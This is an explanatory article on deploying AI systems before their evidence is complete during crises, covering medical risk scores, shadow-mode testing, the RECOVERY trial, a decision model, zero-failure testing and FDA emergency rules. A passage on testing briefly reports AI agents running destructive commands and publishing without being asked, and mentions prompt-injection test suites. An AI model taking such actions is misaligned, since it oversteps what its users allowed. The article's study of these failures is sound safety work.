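# Pressure to deploy unready AI systems during an acute crisis

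## What counts as deploying an unready AI system in a crisis?

An organisation deploys an unready AI system when it uses the system for a task without the evidence normally required, or despite unfavourable evidence. An acute crisis is a sudden emergency with a near deadline and heavy losses from delay, which can give an organisation strong reasons to deploy such a system. A hospital in a pandemic has to triage patients today, a company under cyberattack may lose its network by evening, and an army at war may have to fight before testing is finished. Any of them may have software available that could help but that nobody has shown to work for the task.

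The usual safeguard is an evidence standard, which sets the kind and amount of proof required before anyone may use a system. Regulators set some of these standards by law, and hospitals, companies and armed forces set others for themselves. An emergency puts pressure on both the standard and the people who apply it. A technical objection is a specific claim, put on record by someone such as a statistician or an engineer, that the system is unsafe or does not work for the planned use. An override is a decision to go ahead anyway, made by someone who knows of the objection. An override can be the better choice even when the objector is right about the evidence.

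An AI system is "unready" if it does not meet the normal standard, even where an emergency rule has lowered that standard. A government can lawfully accept less proof during an emergency, so a product that meets only the lowered standard is legal but still unready. An unready system can turn out to work well, just as a thoroughly tested one can fail.

### Readiness belongs to a use

An AI system can be judged ready or unready only for a specific use. The judgment depends on the evidence about how well the system works for that use.

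A hypothetical hospital has a program that gives each patient with a chest infection a score from 0 to 100 for the risk of needing intensive care within two days. Staff built it from three years of records from their own wards and checked it on later patients in the same wards. The program flags anyone who scores 60 or more, and the flags decide the order of the doctors' evening round. The doctors visit every patient, so someone the program wrongly leaves unflagged waits perhaps two hours longer. Then a pandemic fills the emergency department, and a manager proposes using the unchanged program to send home anyone without a flag. A missed patient may now be alone when their breathing fails, and all the evidence for the program comes from people with other infections who were already ill enough for a bed. The program is therefore not ready to be used for sending people home, even though it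 is ready for ordering the round.

The number of patients the program would miss depends on its error rates, which have standard measures. Suppose 1,000 patients come in and 100 of them will need intensive care. Sensitivity is the share of those 100 whom the program flags, so if it flags 80, sensitivity is 80%. Specificity is the share of the other 900 whom it doesn't flag, so if it leaves 810 unflagged, specificity is 90%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who go on to need intensive care. In this example the program flags 170 patients, 80 correctly and 90 wrongly, so its positive predictive value is about 47%.

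Positive predictive value also depends on how common the outcome is. Among 1,000 milder cases, of whom only 20 will need intensive care, the same sensitivity and specificity produce 16 correct flags and 98 false ones, so the predictive value drops to 14%. A supplier could truthfully quote those same figures for sensitivity and specificity in both places.

Lowering the threshold from 60 to 40 would catch more of the sick patients but also flag more of the well ones. The area under the curve, or AUC, summarizes performance over all possible thresholds (the curve plots sensitivity against the rate of false alarms). It equals the chance that a randomly chosen patient who went on to need intensive care had a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not. Random ordering scores 0.5 and perfect ordering scores 1. AUC is useful for comparing programs, but a hospital has to pick one threshold,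 and a good AUC doesn't show how many people that threshold would miss. It also doesn't show whether the program is well calibrated, meaning that about 20 in 100 of the patients it gives a 20% risk actually deteriorate. According to *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, a guide to testing such models, poor calibration is the most common remaining failure in models that have passed some kind of test.

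The same medical tool can work well for one mix of patients and poorly for another. The Wells score, which helps doctors judge whether a patient has a blood clot in a deep vein, was developed with hospital outpatients. *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records* reports that it does not adequately rule out a clot in family doctors' patients. In patients already staying in hospital, it was only slightly better than chance at telling those with a clot from those without, according to *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data*. The same problem arose in an emergency when American hospitals applied the Epic Deterioration Index, a commercial risk score, to COVID-19 patients.

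*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* argues that a good result in one external test cannot certify a model permanently, because patients and the way staff measure things vary from place to place and change over time. An acute crisis can change both within weeks, so a system can become unready even if nobody modifies it.

### The normal route to full use

A model often looks excellent on the data used to develop it, but often does much worse on fresh data, even from the same population. The first serious step is therefore external validation, which means testing the model on people, places or data that played no part in building it. For the invented hospital, this would mean running the program on records from other hospitals. That can expose a reliance on local habits, for instance if doctors at the first hospital order a certain blood test only when they are already worried.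 The guide to evaluating prediction models warns that readers may wrongly take "validated" as a sign of approval for clinical use. A buyer in a hurry is especially likely to make this mistake, since the word can refer to a single test at one other site.

*TRIAGE*, a paper on assessing medical AI, points out that tests on old records also leave out the interruptions, time pressure and missing information of live work, and so can substantially overestimate reliability. Teams can address this with shadow mode, in which the system runs on live cases while staff record its outputs but do not act on them. One group in Britain's National Health Service began this way with an AI that looks for signs of lung cancer in chest X-rays. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes how the team hid the outputs from radiologists, reviewed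 them afterwards, and used the findings to choose settings and prepare the safety documents.

Shadow mode can show how accurate a system is on incoming cases, where delays and incompatible data occur, and how the system fails. *High Time for Pathology AI* notes that it cannot directly show whether the tool saves staff time, because nobody is using the output. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of work on medical AI after development, found that shadow-mode methods vary and are not yet standardised, so readers learn little from a statement that a hospital "ran the tool in shadow mode" unless they also have the number of cases and the results.

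Only live use shows how people act on a system's output. Doctors may ignore a tool that raises too many alarms, or trust it when they should not. Comparing how staff work with and without the system can reveal these problems. A randomised trial is the best way to do this, but it is expensive. Meanwhile, a staged rollout limits the damage by releasing the system first to one ward, or to a small share of a software company's customers, and expanding only if no fault appears. After full release, someone still has to watch for changes in the patients or the equipment.

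All of this takes time, but how long shadow mode must run depends mainly on how quickly outcomes accumulate. If the invented hospital sees ten suitable patients a day, collecting 1,000 cases takes a hundred days. In a surge of a hundred a day, it takes ten days, plus two for the last outcomes to come in. So an emergency that makes waiting more harmful can also speed up the collection of evidence, at least for outcomes that become known quickly.

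### Crisis, race and launch date

Acute crises, commercial deadlines and ongoing races between rivals all hurry deployment. A commercial deadline is a date that an organisation has chosen or agreed to, such as a product launch. A race, such as one between states building autonomous weapons or companies building ever more capable models, has no end date, but the slower party loses its position.

A rough way to tell crisis pressure from competitive pressure is to ask who would lose what if the deployment came three months later. In an acute crisis, people outside the organisation would suffer during that delay regardless of what its competitors did. The difference affects what the pressure can justify, because an exception made for a crisis can end when the crisis does. Competition can be cited as a reason at any time, so an evidence standard that gave way to it would never apply.

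Actual cases mix the three pressures. A supplier with a sales target may be selling to a hospital during an epidemic, and a war can speed up an existing arms race. Later sections use evidence about all three and label each piece by the pressure involved, because a company's rushed launch is only indirect evidence of how a hospital would act in a pandemic.

### Why a crisis favours early use

In an emergency, the losses from delay are easy to see. Health ministries publish daily death counts. Harm from a faulty tool is much harder to identify because it tends to look like harm from the emergency itself. If a patient is sent home because of a wrong risk score and then dies, the death looks like any other from the disease.

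People tend to blame officials for harm they can see. In ordinary times, a reviewer who approves a harmful product can be identified, while most of the people a faster approval would have helped never find out, so caution is safer for the reviewer's career. A crisis can reverse this incentive. An official who held a tool back while people were dying has to explain why, while one who approved it can say that everyone was trying everything. This is an argument from incentives, and it has exceptions. If a failure has one obvious cause, such as a weapon that strikes the wrong building, people still blame whoever approved it.

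A hospital can sign a contract for a supplier's finished product within days, but no one will have completed an external validation for a disease that appeared last month. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *The State of AI Ethics June 2020* (2020) describes technology going into use "in ways hitherto untested at an unrivaled pace". In *How COVID-19 revealed 3 critical AI procurement blindspots*, written for the World Economic Forum, Katz and Sanchez reported that hospitals were turning to AI to spot infections from voices and chest X-rays with little guidance on how to judge whether the tools worked. The same article says these tools "significantly helped" overburdened hospitals, but it is hard to see how anyone could have known that without a way to judge them.

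### Threat rigidity and its tests

Another reason sometimes given is that fewer people make the decisions in a crisis, which leaves fewer chances for an objection to count. The standard source is *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior* (Staw, Sandelands and Dutton, 1981). It argued that a threat has parallel effects on individuals, groups and organisations: people take in less information, control passes to fewer people higher up, and everyone falls back on the response they know best. Staw and colleagues predicted that members of a group would rally to the leader and play down deviant views if they blamed an outside cause and expected to win. They predicted that dissent would appear and control would loosen if members blamed their own failings or expected to lose. They based their argument on earlier research and collected no new data. They also did not regard rigidity as bad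 in general, since a familiar response may be right if conditions have changed only a little.

The theory has conflicting implications for unready AI. Pressure for uniformity would make a technical objection easier to dismiss, but a hospital that falls back on what it knows best would keep its old triage charts instead of adopting the new software. Prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of choice under risk, better explains the appetite for novelty, since on the usual reading it predicts that organisations facing losses take more risks. Some researchers reconcile the two theories by the type of threat: a likely loss pushes organisations into new ventures, while a loss of control makes managers tighten their grip. A pandemic plausibly involves both kinds of threat.

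Research so far has mainly tested whether leaders tighten control in a crisis. In *Tightening the leash after a threat*, Stoker, Garretsen and Soudis (2019) used subordinates' ratings of more than 20,000 managers in 980 organisations across 36 countries to compare 2007 with 2009, before and after the financial crisis. Directive leadership, in which the boss makes the decisions and expects others to carry them out, rose by 0.040 points over those two years. The average year-on-year change was 0.014, but the contrast is weaker than it looks because that figure covers only one year. Stoker and colleagues call the effects relatively small, and the change was no longer statistically significant from 2010. They also cite a study in which firms hit harder by the crisis responded by decentralising.

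The pandemic allowed a second test. Garretsen, Stoker and colleagues (2022), in *The pandemic that shocked managers across the world*, found a rise of 0.094 points during the first lockdown, about an eighth of a standard deviation. The comparison covered 14,591 managers, 1,734 of whom were rated between March and June 2020. The rise was larger in countries with more COVID-19 deaths and did not appear in sectors where most jobs could be done from home. Because the pandemic affected everyone, there was no unaffected comparison group, and Garretsen and colleagues describe the overall rise as an association. There were signs that it was strongest among low-level managers, and closer supervision by a ward manager, for example, is quite different from a decision moving up to the boardroom.

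It is also unclear how long such changes last. They faded quickly after 2008, but the doctoral dissertation *Taking the helm in dire straits* reports a long-lasting increase in directive leadership after the 2016 Brexit referendum. DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than four decades of this literature in *Old Habits Die Hard* and concluded that researchers still need to clarify which threats produce rigidity and under what conditions.

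These surveys do not cover the moment when a junior specialist disagrees with a superior, but an older experiment comes closer. In *Group Decision Making Under Stress*, Driskell and Salas (1991) had 78 male students at a US Navy school judge which of two checkerboard patterns contained more white. Each student had a partner on video, either a lieutenant who outranked him or a seaman whom he outranked, and the partner usually disagreed. Some students were put under stress by being led to expect tear gas in the room and to believe that the team's result depended on them alone. The juniors kept their own answer in 41% of disagreements under stress, compared with 57% without it. The seniors also gave way more often under stress, keeping their answer in about 60% of cases compared with 73%, whereas a simple account of centralisation would predict that they give way less.

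The patterns had no right answer, and deferring to a stranger on a screen is different from deferring to a chief executive. Still, the result suggests that decisions under stress may go wrong because juniors stop objecting, even when their seniors would have listened. Driskell and Salas mention a flight-simulator study in which captains pretended to be partly incapacitated during the final approach. A quarter of the flights "crashed" because the first officer did not take over.

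## When is it right to deploy before the evidence is complete?

Whether a junior specialist should speak up, and whether a superior should listen, depends on the harm waiting would cause and the risks of early use. Doctors debated this publicly in 2020, mostly about drugs, but much of their reasoning also applies to software.

### Does an emergency excuse weaker evidence?

The case for early use is that people die during the delay. On 16 June 2020 the British RECOVERY trial announced that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths among seriously ill COVID-19 patients. *Improving patient recruitment to randomised trials can be cost-effective* (Gkekas, Ronaldson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that announcing the result on 9 April would have saved at least 2,620 more lives in the UK. The result could not have been ready by then, because the trial enrolled its first patient on 19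 March and its main outcome was death within 28 days, so nobody could have completed the follow-up before 16 April. The estimate is therefore probably too high, but some of the patients who died that spring would very likely have lived if their doctors had known that dexamethasone worked.

Waiting can also prevent the evidence from ever being gathered. According to *RECOVERY trial*, an article in the *BMJ*, preparations for research on Ebola treatments took so long that the outbreak had passed before everything was in place, and doctors faced the next wave knowing no more than before.

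Some writers concluded that extraordinary diseases require extraordinary solutions. Solbakk, Bentzen and colleagues (2020), in *Back to WHAT?*, list this as the "exceptionalist argument" in the dispute over human challenge studies, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers, often to test a vaccine. They reject it and oppose all scientific and ethical shortcuts. But someone could reasonably support one kind of exception and oppose another. A challenge study exposes a few dozen volunteers to more risk to get evidence sooner, whereas a doctor who prescribes an untested drug accepts less evidence.

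In "Against pandemic research exceptionalism" (*Science*, April 2020; long extracts in *Panics, Crises and Health Research Ethics*, 2020), the ethicists Alex John London and Jonathan Kimmelman reject the idea that a crisis excuses weaker evidence. They trace it to three assumptions, the first of which is that flawed evidence now is better than stronger evidence later. They reply that urgency does not remove the problems that careful methods exist to solve. Small early studies often show promise that later trials fail to confirm, and few drugs work so well that a small study without randomisation could detect the benefit. When many such studies are run, they produce false leads. Hospitals then spend scarce resources on treatments that do nothing, and patients who have heard that a drug works become reluctant to join a trial that might not give it to them.

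London and Kimmelman also argue that randomising patients is compatible with a doctor's duty of care if experts are genuinely uncertain which treatment is better, because then no patient receives care known to be inferior. They say researchers and their sponsors are not free to design studies as they like, since clinicians and policymakers rely on the results. They argue that a study should meet five conditions: importance, rigorous design, analytical integrity, complete and prompt reporting, and feasibility. Simmons (2020), in *COVID-19 Treatments*, quotes them as saying that the urgency and scarcity of pandemics "heighten the responsibility" of those who run research to coordinate their work. They advise regulators to direct patients to trials rather than grant emergency authorisation to treatments of unproven merit.

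This argument is convincing against bad studies but less so against early use, because it depends on somebody being able to run a good trial before the crisis ends. Where no trial is feasible, regulators who follow this advice would have to refuse the product.

The critical-care doctor Derek Angus had already proposed a way to combine treatment with research. In hospitals that spring, some doctors wanted to give patients whatever might help, while others insisted on trials. In *Optimizing the Trade-off Between Learning and Doing in a Pandemic*, Angus (2020) treats this disagreement as an old problem in organisations, the choice between exploiting what one already believes and exploring to learn more. The best solution is almost always a blend of the two, which Angus calls "learning while doing". A doctor would treat every patient but choose each one's treatment at random from several plausible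 options.

Angus acknowledged the obstacles to running trials. A doctor who thinks a drug more likely to help than harm feels obliged to give it, because the patient is in front of them and the benefit of a trial is remote. Trials also required paperwork and staff time that overwhelmed hospitals could not provide, and hundreds of trials were competing for patients. Angus suggested testing several treatments at once so that fewer patients receive none of them, quickly dropping treatments that perform poorly, building enrolment into hospitals' electronic records, and omitting placebos if they slow the trial down.

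Seymour, McCreary and Stegenga (2020), in *Sensible Medicine*, took a similar middle position, favouring usual care by default and rapid evaluation. Official guidance was mostly similar. *Adapting research ethics for global health crises*, a review of pandemic research guidelines, found that the guidelines' drafters did not mean to lower ethical standards but allowed more flexible ways of meeting them, such as virtual ethics committee meetings.

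### A model of the choice

A simple model shows how much good or harm each approach can be expected to do. Suppose a system works with probability p. It does b units of good a day (such as lives saved) if it works, and h units of harm a day if it does not. The crisis lasts D days, and a test that takes T days reveals for certain whether the system works. An organisation could use the system throughout without testing it. It could test the system first, for example in shadow mode, and use it only if it passes. Or it could use the system while testing it, and withdraw it if it fails.

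The table gives the expected result for a mildly harmful failure (h = 5) and a very harmful one (h = 20), assuming even odds (p = 0.5), a benefit of 10 a day, a 14-day test and a 180-day crisis.

| Policy | Expected net benefit | h = 5 | h = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use unchecked | D[pb − (1 − p)h] | 450 | −900 |
| Test first | (D − T)pb | 830 | 830 |
| Use while testing | Dpb − T(1 − p)h | 865 | 760 |

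Using the system while testing it beats testing first whenever pb is greater than (1 − p)h, that is, whenever the system is expected to do more good than harm on any single day. But the two policies differ only during the T days of the test, so choosing the wrong one loses only 35 units in the mild case and 70 in the severe one. Skipping the test loses far more compared with the best policy, 415 units in the mild case and 1,730 in the severe one.

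The expected gain depends on the starting odds. With h = 5, testing first yields 332 if p is 0.2 and 1,328 if p is 0.8. Using the system unchecked yields −360 and 1,260, so testing first is better in both cases. An organisation would need to be about 87% sure that the system works before using it unchecked became better than waiting for the test. Using it unchecked is never better than using it while testing, as long as the test costs nothing and the organisation actually withdraws a system that fails. The ability to test and withdraw therefore matters more than the starting odds, and an organisation can prepare it in advance. A manager can't do much about whether a supplier's program works, but can make sure that someone records its results and has the authority to switch it off.

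### Relaxing the assumptions

Real tests are sometimes wrong. Suppose the test fails one good system in five and passes one bad system in five. With h = 5, testing first then yields 581 and using the system while testing it yields 616, both still better than the 450 from not testing. If doubling the test to 28 days halved both error rates, the results would rise to 646 and 716. A slower but more accurate test can therefore be worth having even while people are dying, which supports London and Kimmelman's reply about flawed early evidence.

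The model also assumes that early use does not affect the test. If every patient gets the system, there is no comparison group, and people who come to believe in the system may refuse to go without it. With h = 5, early use loses its whole advantage if widespread use lengthens the test from 14 days to 28. A randomised trial or a staged rollout avoids this by giving the system to only some people at first. If a third of patients get it during the test, the organisation gets a third of the gain or loss from early use and keeps a comparison group.

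Some systems also cause immediate harm that withdrawing them cannot undo. When a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers in July 2024, withdrawing the update did not restart the machines that had already received it. Suppose a bad system causes a single irreversible loss on first use, in addition to the daily harm. In the mild case, testing first is better if that loss exceeds 70 units, the benefit of a working system over a week. A weapon or a change to a power grid therefore needs more testing before first use than a program that changes the order in which a doctor sees patients.

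Withdrawal can also be politically hard. By the time a test fails, staff may have reorganised their work around the system, and whoever announced the system would have to admit a mistake. In the mild case, testing first is better than using the system during testing if there is more than about an 8% chance that a failed system stays in use until the crisis ends, or if switching it off is delayed by more than two weeks. Withdrawal does happen. The US regulator revoked its emergency authorisation of the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine in June 2020, soon after RECOVERY found no benefit. But an organisation that doubts it could do the same should test first, since refusing a system is probably easier than withdrawing it.

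Finally, the decision-maker usually doesn't know p. Solbakk and colleagues distinguish risk, where people know the possible outcomes and their probabilities, from strict uncertainty, where they know only the outcomes, and ignorance, where they don't know all the outcomes. Early in a pandemic, deploying a new AI tool usually involves strict uncertainty or ignorance. Leslie (2020), in *Tackling COVID-19 through responsible AI innovation*, reports reviewers' concern that hospitals under strain might adopt prediction models without enough validation. Uncertainty about p is another reason to prefer policies that do well across a wide range of values of p.

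An organisation can also reduce harm by limiting the AI's role. *Considerations, Good Practices, Risks and Pitfalls in Developing AI Solutions Against COVID-19* (Luccioni, Bullock and colleagues, 2020) accepted that developers could not fully validate many tools while knowledge of the virus was changing so fast. It recommended that AI should support human decisions for the time being and not run a process from end to end. That helps only if the human has the time and information to notice an error, which staff in an overcrowded hospital may lack.

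### How fast can good evidence come?

A 14-day test is realistic for some software. The hypothetical hospital in the previous section could gather 1,000 cases and their outcomes in 12 days during a surge. Treatments for a disease that takes weeks to kill need longer tests, and the RECOVERY trial is the best-known example of how quickly researchers can run them.

*RECOVERY Trial*, a case study that the University of Oxford submitted to REF 2021, Britain's national assessment of research, gives the trial's timetable. Oxford had reason to present the trial favourably, but the dates are easy to check. Researchers completed the draft protocol on 10 March 2020. On 16 March England's Chief Medical Officer urged every hospital trust in the National Health Service to take part, and three days later the first patient enrolled. The trial had 10,000 patients by 14 May. When the dexamethasone result came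 out on 16 June, the health service recommended the drug within four hours.

The organisers saved time mainly on administration. According to Oxford Population Health, the department that helped run the trial, it had one main outcome, used a two-page information sheet, and let staff randomise a patient in about five minutes through an online form. Much of the follow-up data came from routine health records. Programmers built the first version of the key computer systems in 72 hours. The committee monitoring the data met every fortnight, whereas such committees usually meet every six to twelve months.

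RECOVERY was also a platform trial, meaning that researchers could add or drop treatments while it ran. The first version compared three drug treatments with usual care, and the organisers added a fourth, the antibiotic azithromycin, after recruitment began. The James Lind Library explains that the organisers made the usual-care group twice as large as each drug group because every drug would be compared with it. In the dexamethasone comparison, this put 2,104 patients on the drug and 4,321 on usual care. The steering committee had calculated that groups of about 2,000 and 4,000 would give at least a 90% chance of detecting a one-fifth reduction in deaths, if 20% of patients died. It closed recruitment to the dexamethasone group on 8 June, without seeing the results.

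Horby, Lim and colleagues (2021) reported the final figures in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. A rate ratio below 1 means fewer deaths with dexamethasone.

| Breathing support at entry | Deaths within 28 days, dexamethasone | Deaths within 28 days, usual care | Rate ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 22.9% | 25.7% | 0.83 (0.75 to 0.93) |
| Mechanical ventilation | 29.3% | 41.4% | 0.64 (0.51 to 0.81) |
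| Oxygen only | 23.3% | 26.2% | 0.82 (0.72 to 0.94) |
| None | 17.8% | 14.0% | 1.19 (0.92 to 1.55) |

Overall, the drug prevented about three deaths per 100 patients. No doctor could have noticed that on their own ward, where chance would easily hide it. Patients who needed no breathing support did not benefit, and the results do not rule out some harm to them. The drug saved many lives but was right only for some patients, just as an AI system is ready only for particular uses.

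The RECOVERY trial used no placebos, as Angus had suggested, and both doctors and patients knew who was getting the drug. That matters less when the outcome is death than when it is something a hopeful doctor might misjudge. About 8% of the usual-care group also received a steroid, which probably made the drug look slightly less effective than it was. The trial kept random assignment and a large number of patients, the features London and Kimmelman most wanted to protect.

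RECOVERY also showed that early expert opinion was a poor guide to which treatments worked. According to REF 2021, guidelines in March 2020 widely recommended hydroxychloroquine and the antiviral combination lopinavir–ritonavir, while most advised against steroids. By July, RECOVERY had found that the two recommended treatments did not work and that a steroid did.

A smaller trial might not have corrected the mistake. *Association of early dexamethasone therapy with mortality in critically Ill COVID-19 patients*, a French study, notes that six other randomised trials found no difference in deaths with steroids. A combined analysis found fewer deaths, but that result depended heavily on RECOVERY. Researchers halted other steroid trials once RECOVERY reported, so some of the six may have been too small to detect a benefit. Anyone who relied on only one of these trials could have rejected a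 drug that works.

Still, RECOVERY took 89 days from first patient to result. With T = 89 and h = 5, the model gives 678 for using the system while testing it, 455 for testing first, and 450 for using it unchecked. Raising h to 20 leaves testing first at 455 but lowers using while testing to 10. When testing takes 89 days, a flat rule of waiting for proof is hard to defend if the system is probably harmless, as is a flat rule of early use if it may do serious damage.

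With more staff, the trial could have been quicker without being less rigorous. It enrolled only about 15% of eligible patients, and the share at individual hospitals ranged from 3% to 80%. Gkekas and colleagues calculate that it would have been cost-effective to raise the overall share to 50% by adding two research nurses at each of the 176 hospital organisations.

RECOVERY had advantages that a test of an AI product may lack. It began with drugs whose side effects doctors already knew, and ran in a national health service with linked records. A software supplier may also change its product halfway through a test. But a hospital can run software in shadow mode on every patient at once without exposing any of them to its mistakes, which no one can do with a drug.

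### What a clean test record proves

Teams in a hurry often point out that nothing has gone wrong so far. The rule of three gives a quick estimate of how high the failure rate could still be. If no failure occurs in n independent trials, one can be 95% confident that the rate is at most about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule, for n above 30, to surgeons reporting no deaths or complications in their operations.

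If each run fails with probability q, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − q)^n. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for q gives approximately 3/n when q is small. A team therefore needs 3,000 runs without a failure to show that a system fails less than once in 1,000 runs, because a system with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 or worse would produce such a record at most one time in twenty. After 100 clean runs, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3%, so a system used 10,000 times a day could still fail 300 times a day.

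A run counts as evidence only if it could have revealed the failure. Suppose the invented hospital wants to show that a better program misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the patients who go on to need intensive care. If one patient in ten goes on to need it, the hospital would need about 30,000 patients to get 3,000 relevant cases. Even in a surge of 100 patients a day, that would take about 300 days.

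A single failure in 3,000 runs raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 1 in 630. Fixing the fault and restarting the test after each failure weakens the guarantee. If the fixes achieve nothing and the true rate stays at 1 in 1,000, each new series of 3,000 runs still has a 5% chance of being clean, and the chance of at least one clean series in 14 attempts is about even. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) raises a related worry, that developers may already have adjusted a system to pass the test.

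Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, offer a method that puts an upper bound on the chance that the next run will show a kind of failure nobody has yet seen. The bound stays valid however often a team checks it, so the team can stop testing as soon as the bound falls below a chosen limit. On records of real coding-agent sessions, the method gave tighter bounds than the standard alternative. It covers only new kinds of failure, so the team still has to fix or plan for the ones it has found.

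An upper bound on a failure rate is higher than the best estimate of that rate, and *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that putting a 95% bound into later decision calculations as a precaution can backfire. After 40 runs without a failure, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 7.5%, but the true rate may be far lower. An official who treats 7.5% as the expected rate could reject a system that would have saved lives. People also die when officials fail to reject a bad system, so the calculation should include everything known about the system and how uncertain that knowledge is.

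The rule does not hold against an adversary, because it assumes that the test runs are a fair sample of later use, and an attacker does not choose inputs at random. If one input in a million makes a security program ignore an intruder, 3,000 ordinary runs will almost certainly miss it, but an attacker who finds that input can use it every time. Testing only against attackers misses failures that happen without one. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures by AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by taking actions such as running commands), lists 92 safety failures with no attacker involved, including destructive commands and unrequested publication. The test suite InjecAgent would not test for these failures, because each of its 1,054 basic cases contains an attacker's instruction. The catalogue is a selection of incidents, so it cannot be used to estimate how often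 they happen.

Runs from the same place are not fully independent either. Three thousand patients at one hospital share its scanners and habits, so their results are little evidence of whether the program will work at the next hospital. Even if it worked well at ten hospitals chosen at random, it could still fail at about a quarter of all hospitals, according to the exact version of the calculation.

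Conditions can also change after the test. Li and colleagues extend their method to cover test tasks that differ from real use in a known way, but in an acute crisis people often don't know what changed until afterwards. If a new variant of the virus brings in younger patients who deteriorate faster, the clean runs from the first wave no longer support the bound, and the hospital has to start a new count of clean runs.

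## What do emergency rules accept in place of ordinary proof?

Few suppliers could produce 3,000 clean runs in the first weeks of a crisis, and emergency law does not require them. American medical law accepts a reasonable belief that a product may work, and the European Union's AI Act lets an authority permit use before the formal assessment is finished. A US federal agency can drop a safety check if an official finds in writing that the check would interfere with critical work. Weapons come under a separate Pentagon directive and waiver board.

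### Emergency authorisation of medical products

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices as well as drugs, and software that diagnoses disease or guides treatment usually counts as a device. Section 564 of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, titled *Authorization for medical products for use in emergencies* in the U.S. Code, lets the FDA authorise an unapproved product, or a new use of an approved one, in an emergency. For example, the supplier of a risk score cleared for setting the order in which doctors see patients on a ward round could ask for permission to sell it for deciding which patients to send home.

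The process has to start with one of four formal findings about the emergency. The Secretary of Homeland Security can find a heightened risk of attack with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear agent, and the Secretary of Defense can find a similar risk to American forces. The Health Secretary can find a public health emergency that affects national security or the health of Americans abroad, or can rely on an official identification of a "material threat". A significant potential for an emergency is enough. The Health Secretary then declares that circumstances justify emergency authorisations. A ransomware attack that shuts down a hospital's computers fits none of the four findings, even if it endangers many patients.

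Emergency use authorisations require a separate finding from an ordinary declaration of a public health emergency, which is made under section 319 of a different law. The United States declared a public health emergency for COVID-19 on 31 January 2020, and according to the FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization*, the finding that allowed authorisations came on 4 February.

Once a declaration is in place, the FDA can authorise a product if four conditions hold. The agent covered by the declaration must be able to cause a serious or life-threatening disease. It must be reasonable to believe, on all the available scientific evidence, that the product "may be effective" in diagnosing, treating or preventing that disease. The known and potential benefits must outweigh the known and potential risks, and there must be no adequate, approved and available alternative. The FDA must also consult three senior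 health officials where feasible, but none of them can block the decision.

For drugs, "may be effective" is a much lower standard than the one for ordinary approval. Ordinary approval requires "substantial evidence" from adequate and well-controlled studies, whereas section 564 calls for such studies only "if available". In its 2017 guidance, *Emergency Use Authorization of Medical Products and Related Authorities*, the FDA acknowledges that the phrase "provides for a lower level of evidence" (quoted in Parasidis, Berman and Zettler, 2021).

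For software, the drop from the ordinary standard to the emergency one is often smaller, because the ordinary standard is already lower. The riskiest devices need a reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, but many others need only clearance, which requires the maker to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. A cleared program may never have been through a clinical trial. Still, the emergency standard, "may be effective", sets no minimum sensitivity and does not require external validation. *Leveraging the FDA's Digital Health Policies for COVID-19 Solutions* (Kayam and Johnson, 2020), a legal bulletin for developers, notes that the FDA lets the type and amount of data vary with the emergency and the product.

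The comparison of benefits and risks resembles the previous section's condition for using a system while testing it, but section 564 does not guarantee the testing. As far as practicable, the FDA must ensure that staff and patients know the product has only emergency authorisation and how much about it is unknown, that patients know they may refuse it, and that someone monitors and reports adverse events. The FDA can choose whether to require anyone to collect and analyse data on how well the product works, so the law permits use with or without such testing.

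Adverse event reports are a poor substitute for such data when the product is a diagnostic program. A doctor may report a rash after a new drug, but if a program wrongly clears a patient who later dies of the epidemic disease, the doctor may have no reason to suspect the program.

An authorisation has no fixed end date. It lasts until the Health Secretary ends the declaration or the FDA revokes the authorisation, for instance because the product no longer meets the conditions. The authorisation of hydroxychloroquine lasted only from 28 March 2020 until June. The government must review each authorisation periodically, and after a year it must explain to the manufacturer in writing what is preventing full approval.

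Temporary authorizations can last for years. According to the FDA's *FAQs on Emergency Use Authorizations (EUAs) for Medical Devices Related to COVID-19* (2026), the declarations for COVID-19 devices stayed in force after the public health emergency expired on 11 May 2023. On 29 June 2026 the Health Secretary found that circumstances no longer justified them, and they will end on 26 December 2026, nearly seven years after the original finding. Even then, the FDA does not intend to object to continued distribution of a device while it decides on the manufacturer's application for ordinary marketing permission, provided it accepted the application for review before that date.

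Specialists who think the FDA has misjudged the evidence have little recourse. The statute commits these decisions to "agency discretion", which under American administrative law largely keeps courts from reviewing them.

### Products that nobody reviews

The FDA can also decide not to enforce its requirements against a whole class of products, which is called enforcement discretion. It doesn't need an emergency declaration to do this. If the agency judges that the class carries little risk, makers can sell products that legally count as devices without the agency reviewing the evidence for any individual product.

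On 26 March 2020 the FDA published such a policy for digital health tools. Kayam and Johnson list what it covered, including symptom checklists, alerts to first responders, and questionnaires that recommend the most suitable type of health facility. In a pandemic, a questionnaire of that last kind may determine whether someone with failing lungs goes to an emergency department or a pharmacy. The bulletin's notes trace each of these items to the FDA's general software guidance of September 2019. This part of the pandemic policy therefore mostly restated what makers could already do, although relying on such a questionnaire had become riskier.

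Two further policies from 2020 mattered more for AI. The FDA's March enforcement policy for non-invasive remote monitoring devices covered products that measure signs such as heart rhythm, blood oxygen and breathing rate, along with some of their software. Its April enforcement policy for imaging systems covered X-ray, CT and ultrasound equipment and some image-analysis software. Both allowed makers of cleared products to make limited changes to the software or the approved uses without a new submission, as long as the change created no undue risk. The maker made the initial judgment about that risk. An outside check is most valuable when the use changes, because readiness depends on the use.

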